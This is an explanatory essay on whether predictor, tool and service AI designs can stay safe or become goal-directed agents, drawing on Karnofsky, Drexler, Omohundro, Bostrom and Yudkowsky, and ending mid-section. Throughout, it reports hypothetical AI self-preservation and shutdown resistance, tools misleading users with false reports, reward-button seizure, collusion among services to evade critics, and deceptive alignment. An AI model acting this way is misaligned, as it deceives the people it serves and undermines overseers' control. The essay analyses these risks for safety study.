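# Whether predictive AI models can stay safe as they improve, or become agents

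## What predictors, tools and agents are, and how one could become another

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs do tasks that people need intelligence to do. Some only make estimates, such as how likely rain is tomorrow, what shape a protein takes, or which word comes next in a text. Others choose actions and carry them out, for instance by writing and running code until a job is finished. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns programs that act, because a very capable program with a badly chosen goal could do great harm while pursuing it. Several researchers have therefore proposed systems that know a great deal but only predict or advise. Critics reply that such systems would not stay limited to predicting and advising, or would be dangerous even if they did. Part of the disagreement comes from writers using the same few terms in different ways.

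### Predictors, narrow models, tools and agents

A predictor is a model that assigns probabilities to data or statements it has not seen, and that its developers score only on how well those probabilities fit. A weather model that gives the chance of rain is a predictor. It is also narrow, meaning that its inputs, outputs and training data all come from one limited domain. A language model is a predictor too, because it gives a probability for each possible next word of a text. It is hardly narrow, since its training text covers nearly everything people write about.

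A tool AI computes and displays an answer or plan and leaves the acting to people. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term. For example, a route planner compares the possible routes to a destination and displays the fastest, but a person drives the car. An agent instead selects its outputs for their effects, so it pursues an outcome and adjusts when something obstructs it. If the planner also controlled the steering wheel, so that the car turned round at a blocked bridge and found another crossing, the car as a whole would be an agent within the domain of driving.

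"Predictor" describes how developers score a model, while "tool" describes what people do with its output. A single system can be both.

### The prediction loss

Training needs a number that says how badly a model is doing. For predictors the usual choice is minus the average log probability that the model assigned to what actually happened:

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the observed outcome in the first case, and so on through N cases. Levine (2026) calls each term the observer's "surprise" in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians.

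If a model forecasts rain with probability 0.8 and it rains, the loss is −ln 0.8, about 0.22. If it stays dry, the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61, because the model gave that outcome a probability of only 0.2. If it rains on 80% of such days, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 0.50. A forecast of 0.9 would average 0.54 and a forecast of 0.7 would average 0.53, so forecasting the true frequency gives the lowest average loss. The remaining 0.50 comes from uncertainty about the weather that can't be reduced given what the forecaster knows. Levine explains that the average loss always splits into a part that no model can remove and a part that measures the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

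The formula takes no account of whether rain is good or bad. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use this fact to argue that a classifier trained on the plain loss has no goal, whereas one trained with double weight on one class has a preference. For example, if errors on rainy days count twice, the best forecast for a day with an 80% chance of rain rises to 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89. "Preference" is a generous word for this bias, though, because overstating the chance of rain does not make rain more likely.

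### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and scaffolds

Pretraining is training on a fixed body of data to predict missing or following parts of it. For a language model, the data are an enormous collection of text. The model takes in a passage and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then computes a loss, which is lower the more probability the model gave to the token the writer used, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that loss slightly. Repeating this a great many times produces a base model. Multiplying its token probabilities together gives a probability for any whole text, which is why Levine can treat the base model as an approximation to the distribution of human writing. Because the text is fixed in advance, a guess has no consequences during pretraining apart from its loss.

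Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs whose results earn a high reward. In the standard form, which Bengio and colleagues describe, training maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To train a route planner this way, developers would let it direct simulated cars and reward early arrival. Training would strengthen any habit that made the cars arrive earlier, including habits nobody intended, such as clogging side streets to keep other traffic off the main road. Developers make chat assistants by training base models further to follow instructions and satisfy users, and they have lately added reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks. Reinforcement learning pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour but does not settle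 which goal they pursue. Levine cautions that a system trained to maximise a reward often does not pursue that reward once it is in use.

A scaffold is ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and gives it memory, tools or the power to act. Suppose the code sends a language model a request to book the cheapest train to Lyon and prompts it to predict what a competent assistant would do next. The code carries out the answer on a booking site, adds the resulting web page to the text, and prompts the model again. The model's weights never change, and each call is still a prediction of text, but the loop as a whole compares fares, tries another date when a train is full, and stops when it has a ticket. Bengio and colleagues, who propose a non-agentic design, list this kind of loop among the ways a user could turn that design into an agent, on purpose or by accident.

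### Agency as a matter of degree

Behaviour is goal-directed when it reliably reaches one kind of outcome from many starting points. It can be more or less goal-directed, because the number of starting points can vary. Levine describes a scale with a thermostat near the bottom, a chess engine that plans many moves ahead above it, and at the top a human who chooses goals, revises them and works at them for decades. Exactly what increases along this scale is still an open question. One proxy is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. By May 2026, this had reached about sixteen hours on one set of software tasks.

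Interfering with a system reveals more about it than watching it does. A thermostat copes with a cold night, but if someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of the heater, it will call for more cooling as the room gets colder. A system that kept succeeding after such changes would need some representation of what causes what. Levine presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes this precise for a simple class of decision problems. If an agent responds nearly optimally to every local change in its environment, knowing which change is in force, then its choices determine an approximately correct causal model of that environment. Robustly pursuing a goal therefore requires knowledge of the world. The theorem gives no reason to think that a system with such knowledge must also have a goal, and proposals for powerful pure predictors depend on its being possible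 to have the knowledge without the goal.

### Two ways to decide what counts as an agent

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), defines agency by behaviour alone. A system is an agent if it consistently steers outcomes towards particular targets despite obstacles. A chess program qualifies because it steers the game towards checkmate whatever the opponent plays, whether or not it "wants" to win.

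Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars". Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. Intelligence is knowledge together with the ability to learn and reason. A system can have more or less of each. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, including Bengio, restate this scheme in *The Scientist AI*. They illustrate affordances with a weighing scale, which can only display weights, and a language model with internet access, which can send emails and run code.

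Applied to the running examples, with the scaffolded language model added, the two accounts give the following.

| System | Behavioural definition | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | Not an agent: its forecasts do not steer the weather | Displays probabilities | None under the plain prediction loss | High in one domain |
| Route planner on a screen | Borderline: it finds a way round closures, but only the driver moves | Displays a route | Present: it ranks fast routes above slow ones | Narrow |
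| Base language model | Not an agent: it continues any text, towards no constant outcome | Outputs text | None as trained | Broad |
| Language model in a scaffold | An agent, so far as it gets past obstacles to the set goal | Whatever the code can do | Supplied by the text of the request | Broad |

The planner is hard to classify under the behavioural definition because the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The planner moves nothing by itself, but together with an obedient driver it gets around every closed road and reaches the destination. The three-part account avoids this question and attributes the planner's safety to its weak affordances and narrow knowledge. A screen is still an affordance of a sort, though, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a system that only answers questions affects the world through the people who act on its answers.

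Behavioural tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try, and the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goals and beliefs. The three-part account relies largely on the training objective as evidence of goal-directedness, and that evidence is reliable only if training produced the kind of system the objective describes. The scheme's advocates have also become a little more cautious in their claims for it. The 2025 paper held that eliminating any one component would be enough to protect against most categories of loss-of-control risk, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues say that removing one "substantially reduces" the associated risks.

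### Instrumental goals, and the condition behind them

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a system can be dangerous even if its goal is harmless, which makes it more important to know whether a system has a goal at all. The paper's example, which Omohundro develops in the transcript of his conference presentation, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it rates that outcome very low, and if it is capable enough to foresee being switched off, it will act to prevent it. For similar reasons, it will try to gain computing power and other resources, and to keep anyone from changing its goal. Programmers don't have to build in any of this behavior. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them to appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

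The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He observes that some intermediate aims improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these "instrumental" goals. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a superintelligence that cared only about calculating the decimals of pi would have reason, in many situations, to gather unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent that can't easily expand, or one surrounded by equally strong rivals, may find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says the argument needs an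 account of what it means to "promote" a goal, for instance whether raising the probability of success is enough.

The argument that advanced AI systems would try to preserve themselves applies only to systems that act in pursuit of a goal. Omohundro's abstract refers to advanced AI systems "of any design", but he begins his talk by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by acting in the world. Bostrom starts his case for self-preservation from an agent with a final goal that extends some way into the future. A weather model has no such goal for a shutdown to interfere with, even if it becomes ten times as accurate. A route planner does rank outcomes, but they are routes on a map, and its search doesn't include options such as guarding its power supply. If the argument is right, a more capable predictor becomes dangerous in this particular way once it has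 acquired a final goal and acts on it, so the dispute is about how that could happen.

### Four ways a predictor could come to act as an agent

The possible routes differ in where the goal comes from.

A predictor might acquire a goal from its scoring rule if training rewards it for influencing events. When a forecast is scored on how events turn out after people have acted on it, the model can reduce its loss either by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues raise this concern about any system that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions.

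The model might contain an inner optimiser, a search process inside the trained network that pursues its own objective. This can happen even if the scoring rule has no flaw, because the objective comes from the particular solution that training happened to find.

The model might imitate agents in its data, in which case the goal comes from the people who wrote the text. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that human writing comes from agents with purposes, so a faithful sample of it will often read like what someone pursuing a goal would do next, especially if the opening sets up that goal.

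Finally, people might train the predictor to act with reinforcement learning, or build a scaffold that lets it take actions. The goal then comes from a developer or user who wanted an agent.

A precaution against one of these may not prevent the others. Training only on a fixed archive of past data removes any reward for influencing events, but the archive may still contain many scheming characters for the model to imitate. And even if a model has no trace of a goal after training, someone can turn it into an agent the same day by running it in a loop that makes bookings.

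## Karnofsky's and Drexler's case for tools and services

If a few lines of code can turn a predictor into an agent, leaving them out should keep it from becoming one that way. Much of the case for tool AI rests on this observation. Karnofsky made the case in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, after people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected somebody to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It expected the AGI to maximise a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and wanted to work out in advance how to write a "Friendly" one, reasonably close to what people want.

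Karnofsky thought a machine of this kind would be extraordinarily dangerous even with careful designers. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched one on, even after a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its Friendly design. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this estimate. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them along the way, which a tool would allow.

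### Displaying an answer instead of carrying it out

Karnofsky's route planner is Google Maps, which scores each route on factors such as distance and likely traffic. A user who dislikes the best-scoring one can change the settings and look at another. The program has no reason to trick anybody into taking a particular road. Karnofsky writes the difference between a tool and an agent as two short programs that share their first step:

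- Step 1, in both: find the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D.
- Step 2, in a tool: display A, its likely effects and the other actions that score well.
- Step 2, in an agent: carry out A.

Both programs contain the word "maximise", but in the tool it describes a calculation over a list of options, and neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to make P large in the world. Karnofsky therefore calls it a category error to say that such a program "wants" something. He also distinguishes tools from the "oracles" that earlier writers had discussed. Those writers mostly pictured a question-answering AI with its own utility function that people would have to confine. A tool in his sense has no aims, so people would not need to confine it.

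Karnofsky expected AGI to work as a tool by default, since practically all software could already run as one. Even Watson, the program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its candidate answers with their scores instead of speaking one. He also suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. If so, programmers could write the listing and scoring and leave out the execution.

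This intuition fits today's language models only in part. A language model's first step comes from training rather than from code that programmers write, and nobody can point to the line where the model lists its options. Half of Karnofsky's proposal still works, because a developer can decline to connect the output to anything that acts. The other half was to display the reasoning so that people could check it, which is much harder when the calculation runs through billions of learned numbers. Karnofsky did allow that some routes to AGI, such as a black-box copy of a human mind, might have no tool mode, and he thought such routes would mostly rule out a Friendliness theory too.

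Karnofsky had already heard from some people that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, which would make it an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement, stop, and yield a new tool. Others worried that a tool would have to gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is a way of acting. In Karnofsky's definition of a tool, the data set D is fixed. If more data would help, the tool displays a proposal to collect it, and people decide whether to do so. Others argued that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would not slow down to apply a Friendliness theory either, and that the remedy would be security measures to stop them.

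Readers criticized the argument in the comments on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of his essay. Several pointed out that people can use tools to build agents, and that agents' speed will lead people to hand them more and more work. One reader imagined a tool that calculates how to bring about peace on earth and displays "press Enter for achieving peace". In that scenario, only crickets are left two years later. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute made a similar point in his reply later in 2012, arguing that a capable enough planner is dangerous even if it never acts.

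A more technical comment concerned the scoring in step 1. The program could predict what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if it displays that action, and these predictions can differ a great deal. Suppose a back road takes 30 minutes, the motorway takes 40, and driving through town takes 60. Only 30% of drivers follow a suggestion to use the back road, while 90% follow a suggestion to use the motorway. Everyone else drives through town. A planner that scores each route by what happens if the driver takes it will display the back road. A planner that scores each display by what happens afterwards gets 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 60 = 51 minutes for the back road and 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42 for the motorway, so it displays the motorway. It would score better still by displaying the back road with a false report of an accident in town.

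Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to mislead people is therefore true of the first planner but false of the second, although both only display things. A tool's safety depends on how its developers define the score as well as on its lack of an "execute" step.

### Services instead of one machine

Whereas Karnofsky left actions to people, K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would let AI systems act but limit their tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) analyzes AI in terms of services. An AI service is a system that performs a bounded task for a client, with bounded time and resources. The client may be a person or another program. A self-driving car provides such a service, even though it is an agent on the road.

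Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translation service takes in one text and returns another. More knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, perhaps more than any human has, would improve its translations, and it would still have no goal beyond translating the text it is given. Drexler also separates learning from competence. Developers can train a system, then release it to perform its task without changing. They usually gather the experience of many copies in one place, as with cars that send their driving data back to the manufacturer instead of each improving itself. With N cars, experience accumulates N times as fast, and each car's share of the training cost falls to 1/N.

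Bostrom argued that agents with a wide range of final goals would seek resources and try to stay in operation. Drexler accepts this for goals of indefinite scope and duration, but uses Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" to argue against the general conclusion. According to the thesis, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on which final goal it could have. If so, a very intelligent system could have the final goal of translating one page by noon. Acquiring a power station would not help with that, and planning to acquire one would waste time. Drexler expects developers who optimise for quality and cost to remove such planning, which would leave the components of an AI development system no time to plan for world domination.

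However, a task with a narrow subject can still be unbounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that a machine told to play the best possible game of chess could pursue that goal by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A bounded task must limit time and resources, and the machine must be able to finish it. The argument from efficiency is also incomplete, because developers can remove only the waste they notice, and a little off-task planning might use too few resources to show up in the measurements.

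### Faster research without a self-improving machine

Drexler thinks AI progress could plausibly accelerate without a program that improves itself. Many accounts of dangerous AI begin with such a program, which becomes better at improving itself and soon far exceeds human intelligence. Drexler argues that if advances in AI can automate human tasks in general, they can automate the tasks of AI research, because people do those too. Better AI then speeds up the research that produces better AI.

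AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as searching for network designs, choosing training settings, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Drexler cites work from 2017 in which programs searched for better network designs and training algorithms within limits that people had set. If automation spreads from job to job, progress can become very fast without any one system rewriting itself.

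Such a collection of services could be as general as an AGI, because it would include the service of developing new services. A client who needed something that no existing service provided would ask for a new one. Drexler says that the "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" is in effect equivalent to the "general" in AGI. He thinks people could oversee the development of these services without slowing it much. Basic research on algorithms has few direct effects on the world and needs little supervision. Applications need much more, but finding out what the client wants is part of making a useful product anyway.

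Karnofsky and Drexler disagree about the order of events, but both conclude that people would have something very useful before they had a dangerous agent. Karnofsky expected that a program able to improve itself in the relevant way would arrive with strong AGI or after it, so its makers could already use it as a powerful tool. Drexler expects skill at AI development to come before the broad skills needed to seize power, so developers could first use that skill in ordinary research. Neither argument shows that people would stop at tools and services. Drexler expects somebody to build AGI eventually unless others actively prevent it, and concedes that advanced services would make AGI easier to build. He hopes that by then the same services will also help with security and with solving the control problem.

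### How separate services might develop a drug

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the Singularity Institute's later name), had asked what a superintelligent system might do if people told it to cure cancer. It might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on, since nothing in the instruction forbids this. Drexler replies that nobody has to give the whole job to one system. Combining his account of biomedical research with his scheme for engineering design gives roughly this division of labour:

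| Service | Task | What it hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Discuss with doctors what a new drug should do | A description that the doctors confirm |
| Specification | Turn the description into measurable targets and limits, such as potency and toxicity | A formal specification |
| Generation | Propose molecules | A list of candidates |
| Simulation | Predict each candidate's effects and score them | A ranked list |
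| Criticism | Look for side effects and for errors in the predictions | A list of problems |
| Trial planning | Propose experiments and budgets | A plan that people accept or reject |
| Monitoring | Compare results in patients with the predictions | A report that developers use to upgrade the other services |

None of the tasks in the table is "cure cancer". The generator's task ends when it has produced a list of molecules, and kidnapping people would not help it do that. People choose the disease, approve the trials and can reject any list. Drexler regards this oversight as part of medical research, and laws and institutional rules already require much of it.

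The protection depends on the services staying separate in training as well as in the diagram. If a company trained the whole chain together and rewarded it for each approved drug, the generator might learn to propose molecules whose side effects the simulator fails to predict, because those are the ones that get through. Every service would still do the job in its row, but the reward would have given the chain a bad shared goal.

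### Why a set of services need not maximise one thing

Drexler complains that people in informal discussions often assume that a set of rational AI systems must behave as a single agent. The idea draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that if an agent's choices satisfy certain consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

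Drexler first observes that the conditions are easy to satisfy. A program that does nothing satisfies them, and so does a program that acts only once, because a single choice can't contradict another. A fixed predictor also satisfies them, however much it knows, and we can't infer from this whether it has plans for the world.

He then points out that there is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents. A group may have no utility function even if each member does. Suppose three services review three bridge designs, and the majority decides between any two. The cost reviewer ranks them A, B, C; the safety reviewer B, C, A; and the maintenance reviewer C, A, B. The group then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. A utility function u for the group would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

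A group of services also differs from a single agent in practice, because a client can show one service's proposal to a competing service that has no stake in defending it. Treating the group as a single agent assumes that the client doesn't have this option.

These arguments refute the claim that a set of services must maximise a single utility function, but the set could still behave as an agent in a looser sense. A company whose departments disagree may repeatedly violate the conditions of the theorem and still move towards higher sales, finding a way round most obstacles. That behaviour counts as agency under the behavioural definition, and it can do harm.

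### Evolution, training and what AI systems want by default

In later work, Drexler asks why people expect intelligent machines to have drives at all. In November 2025 he sent out an essay, "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything", which he revised and renamed *The Resource Frame* in January 2026. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of his articles, he writes that the first title "drops important qualifiers".

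The essay starts from the premise that what exists depends on what a selection process keeps. Evolution acts on whole organisms. An animal that fails to preserve itself leaves no descendants, so self-preservation underlies all its other abilities. In machine learning, selection acts on a system's parts and methods. Training keeps the network settings that lower the loss, and researchers keep the architectures, training procedures and datasets that yield useful systems. Neither process rewards an individual system for continuing to exist.

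Drexler infers that many features organisms need are optional for AI. A model doesn't have to reproduce, because developers can copy it, and it doesn't have to act to survive, because it loses nothing while stored on a disk. He calls the resulting default "responsive agency", meaning that the system applies its intelligence to a task when somebody prompts it or gives it a role. It may reason about goals, including survival, without organising its behaviour around them.

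The comparison with evolution explains why AI systems need not start with a survival instinct. It is a weaker reply to Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument, which depends on the system having a final goal, not a survival instinct. Drexler accepts the argument for systems with final goals but complains that many writers have dropped this condition. The remaining dispute is about how often training and use will produce systems that act on final goals.

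To address that question, Drexler distinguishes foundational from contingent agency. Foundational agency would be inherent in intelligence, so every sufficiently capable system would have it. Contingent agency comes from particular choices and circumstances, which people can in principle change. He names several sources of contingent agency. Reinforcement learning through interaction with an environment and imitation of the people who wrote the training text can both produce goal-directed behaviour. Designers may also build systems that maintain goals over long periods. Profit maximisation by companies or by AI systems themselves can encourage agency too, and he considers this source worse than the others.

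He limits the concession with two points. Rewards in reinforcement learning adjust a model's parameters, and training a system to win a game does not by itself teach it to want to play. Learned patterns also depend on context, so he expects developers to be able to change them more easily than a foundational drive, though he does not measure how much more easily. What he calls "contingent" may still be common, because developers have strong commercial reasons to create several of the conditions on his list, and some of them are routine in training current language models.

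Drexler also warns that AI systems could be dangerous without survival drives, because developers keep the systems that people like, much as farmers bred docile cattle and useful dogs. Over time, this could produce systems that are extremely good at giving people what they appear to want. He points to social media algorithms, which were selected to hold users' attention and do so by feeding addiction and polarisation. A very capable system of this kind could weaken people's judgment and change their values without pursuing a goal of its own, which Drexler thinks may make the danger harder to notice.

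Drexler ends the essay by arguing that those who expect disaster must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, whereas he needs only to show that some designs do not. Showing this would establish that safe and capable systems are possible, but not that the world will be safe, because other people may choose other designs. His opponents also don't need to prove that every capable AI becomes dangerous. They could argue that dangerous agents are likely under the conditions in which companies build AI, and a few safe designs would not refute that.

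### Planning, choice, action and assessment

In his framework essay, Drexler proposes handling large undertakings with the division of labour that people already use to build spacecraft. Several AI models propose competing plans and criticise one another's. People choose among the plans, while other AI systems point out problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems then carry out pieces of the chosen plan, each with a fixed budget and limited authority. Other systems assess the results, and people revise or drop the plan.

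In this scheme a plan is a document, and discarding it harms no one's interests. Drexler thinks the scheme also avoids the problem of "corrigibility", the difficulty of getting an agent to accept correction that would interfere with its goal. If revision is part of the plan from the start, no component has a reason to resist it. He believes that even superintelligent systems could fill the roles, and that greater intelligence would make them better at each one.

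Drexler no longer needs every component to be trustworthy, because a rival planner or a critic can expose a flaw that one planner hides. The remaining risks he lists include reward hacking, human misuse, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because it is being observed. He describes these as problems of engineering and governance, not inevitable results of capability. He may be right, but people might still fail to solve them in time.

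### Whether the services could add up to an agent

A single agent also plans, chooses, acts and assesses the results. When these four stages are connected in a loop, the whole system can steer towards an outcome and adjust when something goes wrong. Drexler wants this ability because a project like reaching the Moon requires it. His scheme differs from the agent he wants to avoid mainly in that humans do the choosing and each component has a limited job.

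In the 2019 report, Drexler expects AI to take over fast tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. He expects leaders to keep strategic decisions, because quality matters more there and the stakes are higher. He reasons that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader short of time could look through them and make a "quick, gut choice". But this would be a weak form of control, because the systems would already have made most of the decision by choosing which options to offer, and a leader who always picked the first one would add almost nothing.

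The services might also work together against their users. Drexler replies that such collusion is fragile. It is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with one another repeatedly and can see one another's actions, and when only some of them need to take part. Developers can avoid these conditions by using many systems with different training and opposed tasks, giving each only the information it needs, and restarting them without memory between problems. One honest critic may then be enough to expose a deception. He adds that a fixed function cannot negotiate or adapt its behaviour to another system's purpose.

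How much protection the critics give depends on how different they are from one another. Suppose each of ten critics has a 50% chance of missing a deceptive answer. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it in 0.5¹⁰ of cases, or about one in a thousand. Now suppose that in 5% of cases they share a blind spot because they learned from the same data. The chance that all ten miss the deception rises to about 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 5.1%, and adding more critics of the same kind cannot bring it below 5%. Drexler allows for this by including similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier. A company that builds its planners and critics from one base model saves money but loses part of the protection. Similar training could also lead such systems to favour the same bad plan without negotiating.

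Agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone colluding. Drexler observes that the services in an economy already show tendencies resembling instrumental goals, since useful software stays in use and companies that provide value gain resources. He compares these tendencies to "tropisms", like a plant's growth towards light, and denies that they amount to a will. But he says there is no sharp line between agents and non-agents, and he is concerned about unintended agent-like behaviour among connected services. He also warns about a system with access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. Such a system could hire other AI services for every step, and each of those services might be bounded.

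### What Drexler leaves unanswered

Even sympathetic readers find it hard to get definite answers from Drexler's work. In *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt says he has read Drexler on the future of AI for more than a decade and loves the work, but that it can be tricky or frustrating. One commenter called the recent articles mostly "vague big metaphors that fail to explain anything mechanistically". When a critic pressed the same point in the parallel Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Cotton-Barratt answered that Drexler's writing had been singularly helpful to his thinking. Another reader there had just recommended it to someone working on controlling AI by splitting up its tasks.

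The complaint is too strong for the 2019 report, which describes a design process stage by stage and lists conditions that help or hinder collusion. It is fairer to the later essays. *The Resource Frame* acknowledges that it gives no detailed account of how structured organisations of AI systems would work at different scales or cope with particular failures. A developer following Drexler's advice would also need to know how tightly services can be connected before the whole starts to behave as an agent. Drexler called for further study of that question in 2019, and neither later essay supplies a test.

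## Yudkowsky's and Soares's case that capable planning tools are already dangerous

Drexler treats a plan as a document that people can read and throw away. Yudkowsky and Soares think much of the danger arises before anyone reads the plan, while a system is working out which plan would succeed. If they are right, a tool that finds brilliant plans but leaves people to carry them out is only somewhat safer than an agent.

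### What a planner does before it displays a plan

Yudkowsky published his answer to Karnofsky in June 2012. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Tool AI* describes it as a list of ways in which tools would be about as hard to specify and make safe as agents. Yudkowsky examined a short program that Karnofsky had sketched in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the sketch, the tool first works out what the user wants and then scores every possible action. Yudkowsky replied that this leaves the hard parts unexplained: understanding the user, modelling the world, searching for plans and explaining the result.

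No program can check every possible plan. If a plan has 10 steps and 20 options at each step, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible plans, and checking them at a million per second would take about four months. With 20 steps, it would take more than three trillion years. Real planners therefore skip almost all plans and use rules of thumb to decide where to look. Yudkowsky's example is weighted A*, a standard route-finding method that guarantees only that its route is within a known factor of the shortest. The result then depends partly on how plans are scored and partly on which plans the method tends to generate. This hardly matters for a drive to the airport, but it could matter a lot for a plan to redesign a country's power supply.

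Searching well can also take a lot of intelligence. Anyone can calculate what a given sequence of moves does to a Rubik's cube, but Yudkowsky says mathematicians and programmers took about thirty years to produce a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A planner that beat humanity at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own programs. Yudkowsky concludes that running a human-like prediction routine on faster hardware won't produce such a planner.

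People would then have to understand the answer. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Yudkowsky also imagined a planner that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, when nobody can confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. A program such as AlphaFold 2 can now help check the fold, but users would be relying on one machine to verify another, and they could not learn from the fold alone what the protein does in a patient.

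Requiring the tool to give accurate reports can make matters worse. In an example Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the report was accurate. If developers instead score the tool only on the outcome, it can score higher by telling a useful lie. Both failures come from scoring the display instead of the plan, as in the example of the back road and the motorway. Yudkowsky replies that separating the display from the plan is much easier in English than in mathematics.

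Yudkowsky cited the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who had specified an AI called AIXI in exact equations. After some discussion, Hutter accepted that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. The example shows that exact mathematics can expose a hidden danger, but AIXI is an agent that maximises reward, so it doesn't show that a tool's mathematics would contain such a danger. Yudkowsky said that no particular failure was certain. He also admitted that he had made little progress on stating precisely what people gain when a human approves a machine's plan, which leaves open how much safety Karnofsky's proposal would provide.

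### Ten plans for a hospital

Suppose 100 patients a year die of infections they caught in one hospital. The managers ask a tool for ten plans, ranked by how many of these deaths each would prevent in the first year. The tool's predictions are correct, and it shows every column below except the last.

| Rank | Plan | Deaths prevented in the hospital | Deaths caused elsewhere or later |
|---|---|---|---|
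| 1 | Give every patient a last-resort antibiotic on arrival | 80 | 400, as bacteria become resistant |
| 2 | Turn away patients likely to catch infections | 70 | 120, among people without treatment |
| 3 | Send infected patients home early | 65 | 90, at home |
| 4 | Test everyone and isolate carriers | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | Convert wards to single rooms | 45 | 0 |
| 6 | Hire more nurses | 40 | 0 |
| 7 | Monitor handwashing | 35 | 0 |
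| 8 | Remove catheters sooner | 30 | 0 |
| 9 | Improve ventilation | 15 | 0 |
| 10 | Put up posters | 5 | 0 |

The top plan prevents 80 deaths and causes 400, while the fourth prevents 50 and causes none. The harmful plans rank highest because the score counts only hospital deaths within a year, and a plan can reduce those by making people die elsewhere or later. The tool omitted the last column because nobody asked for it, not to deceive anyone or pursue a goal of its own.

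A doctor would reject the first plan immediately, and the managers could ask the tool to count deaths elsewhere. Both remedies work because doctors already know about resistant bacteria. Yudkowsky worries about plans so far beyond human knowledge that nobody knows which outcome the tool has failed to count.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalised conversation between the blogger Raemon and the researcher John Wentworth, makes a more general argument. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most plans near the top involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring them conflict with human values, which are complicated and hard to specify. Someone who asks a machine for 100 plans would therefore be wrong to expect half of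 them to be reasonable.

Wentworth counts plans as if a planner were equally likely to choose any of them, which is not true of any real planner. A language model is more likely to produce plans that resemble what people write, and most people who write about curing cancer propose laboratory work and clinical trials. Wentworth's argument becomes stronger as developers push a planner harder towards the highest-scoring plans, because resemblance to human plans then matters less.

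### Planning for a situation that isn't real

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky debated online in September 2021 whether a system could plan without caring about the outcome. Soares moderated. Ngo proposed a planner that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a plan that leads from one to the other. The situation can be imaginary. If users describe a fictional town about to flood, the planner will write an evacuation plan for it. Ngo argued that such a system reasons about consequences without trying to bring any about, unlike a system that chooses its words to get something it wants.

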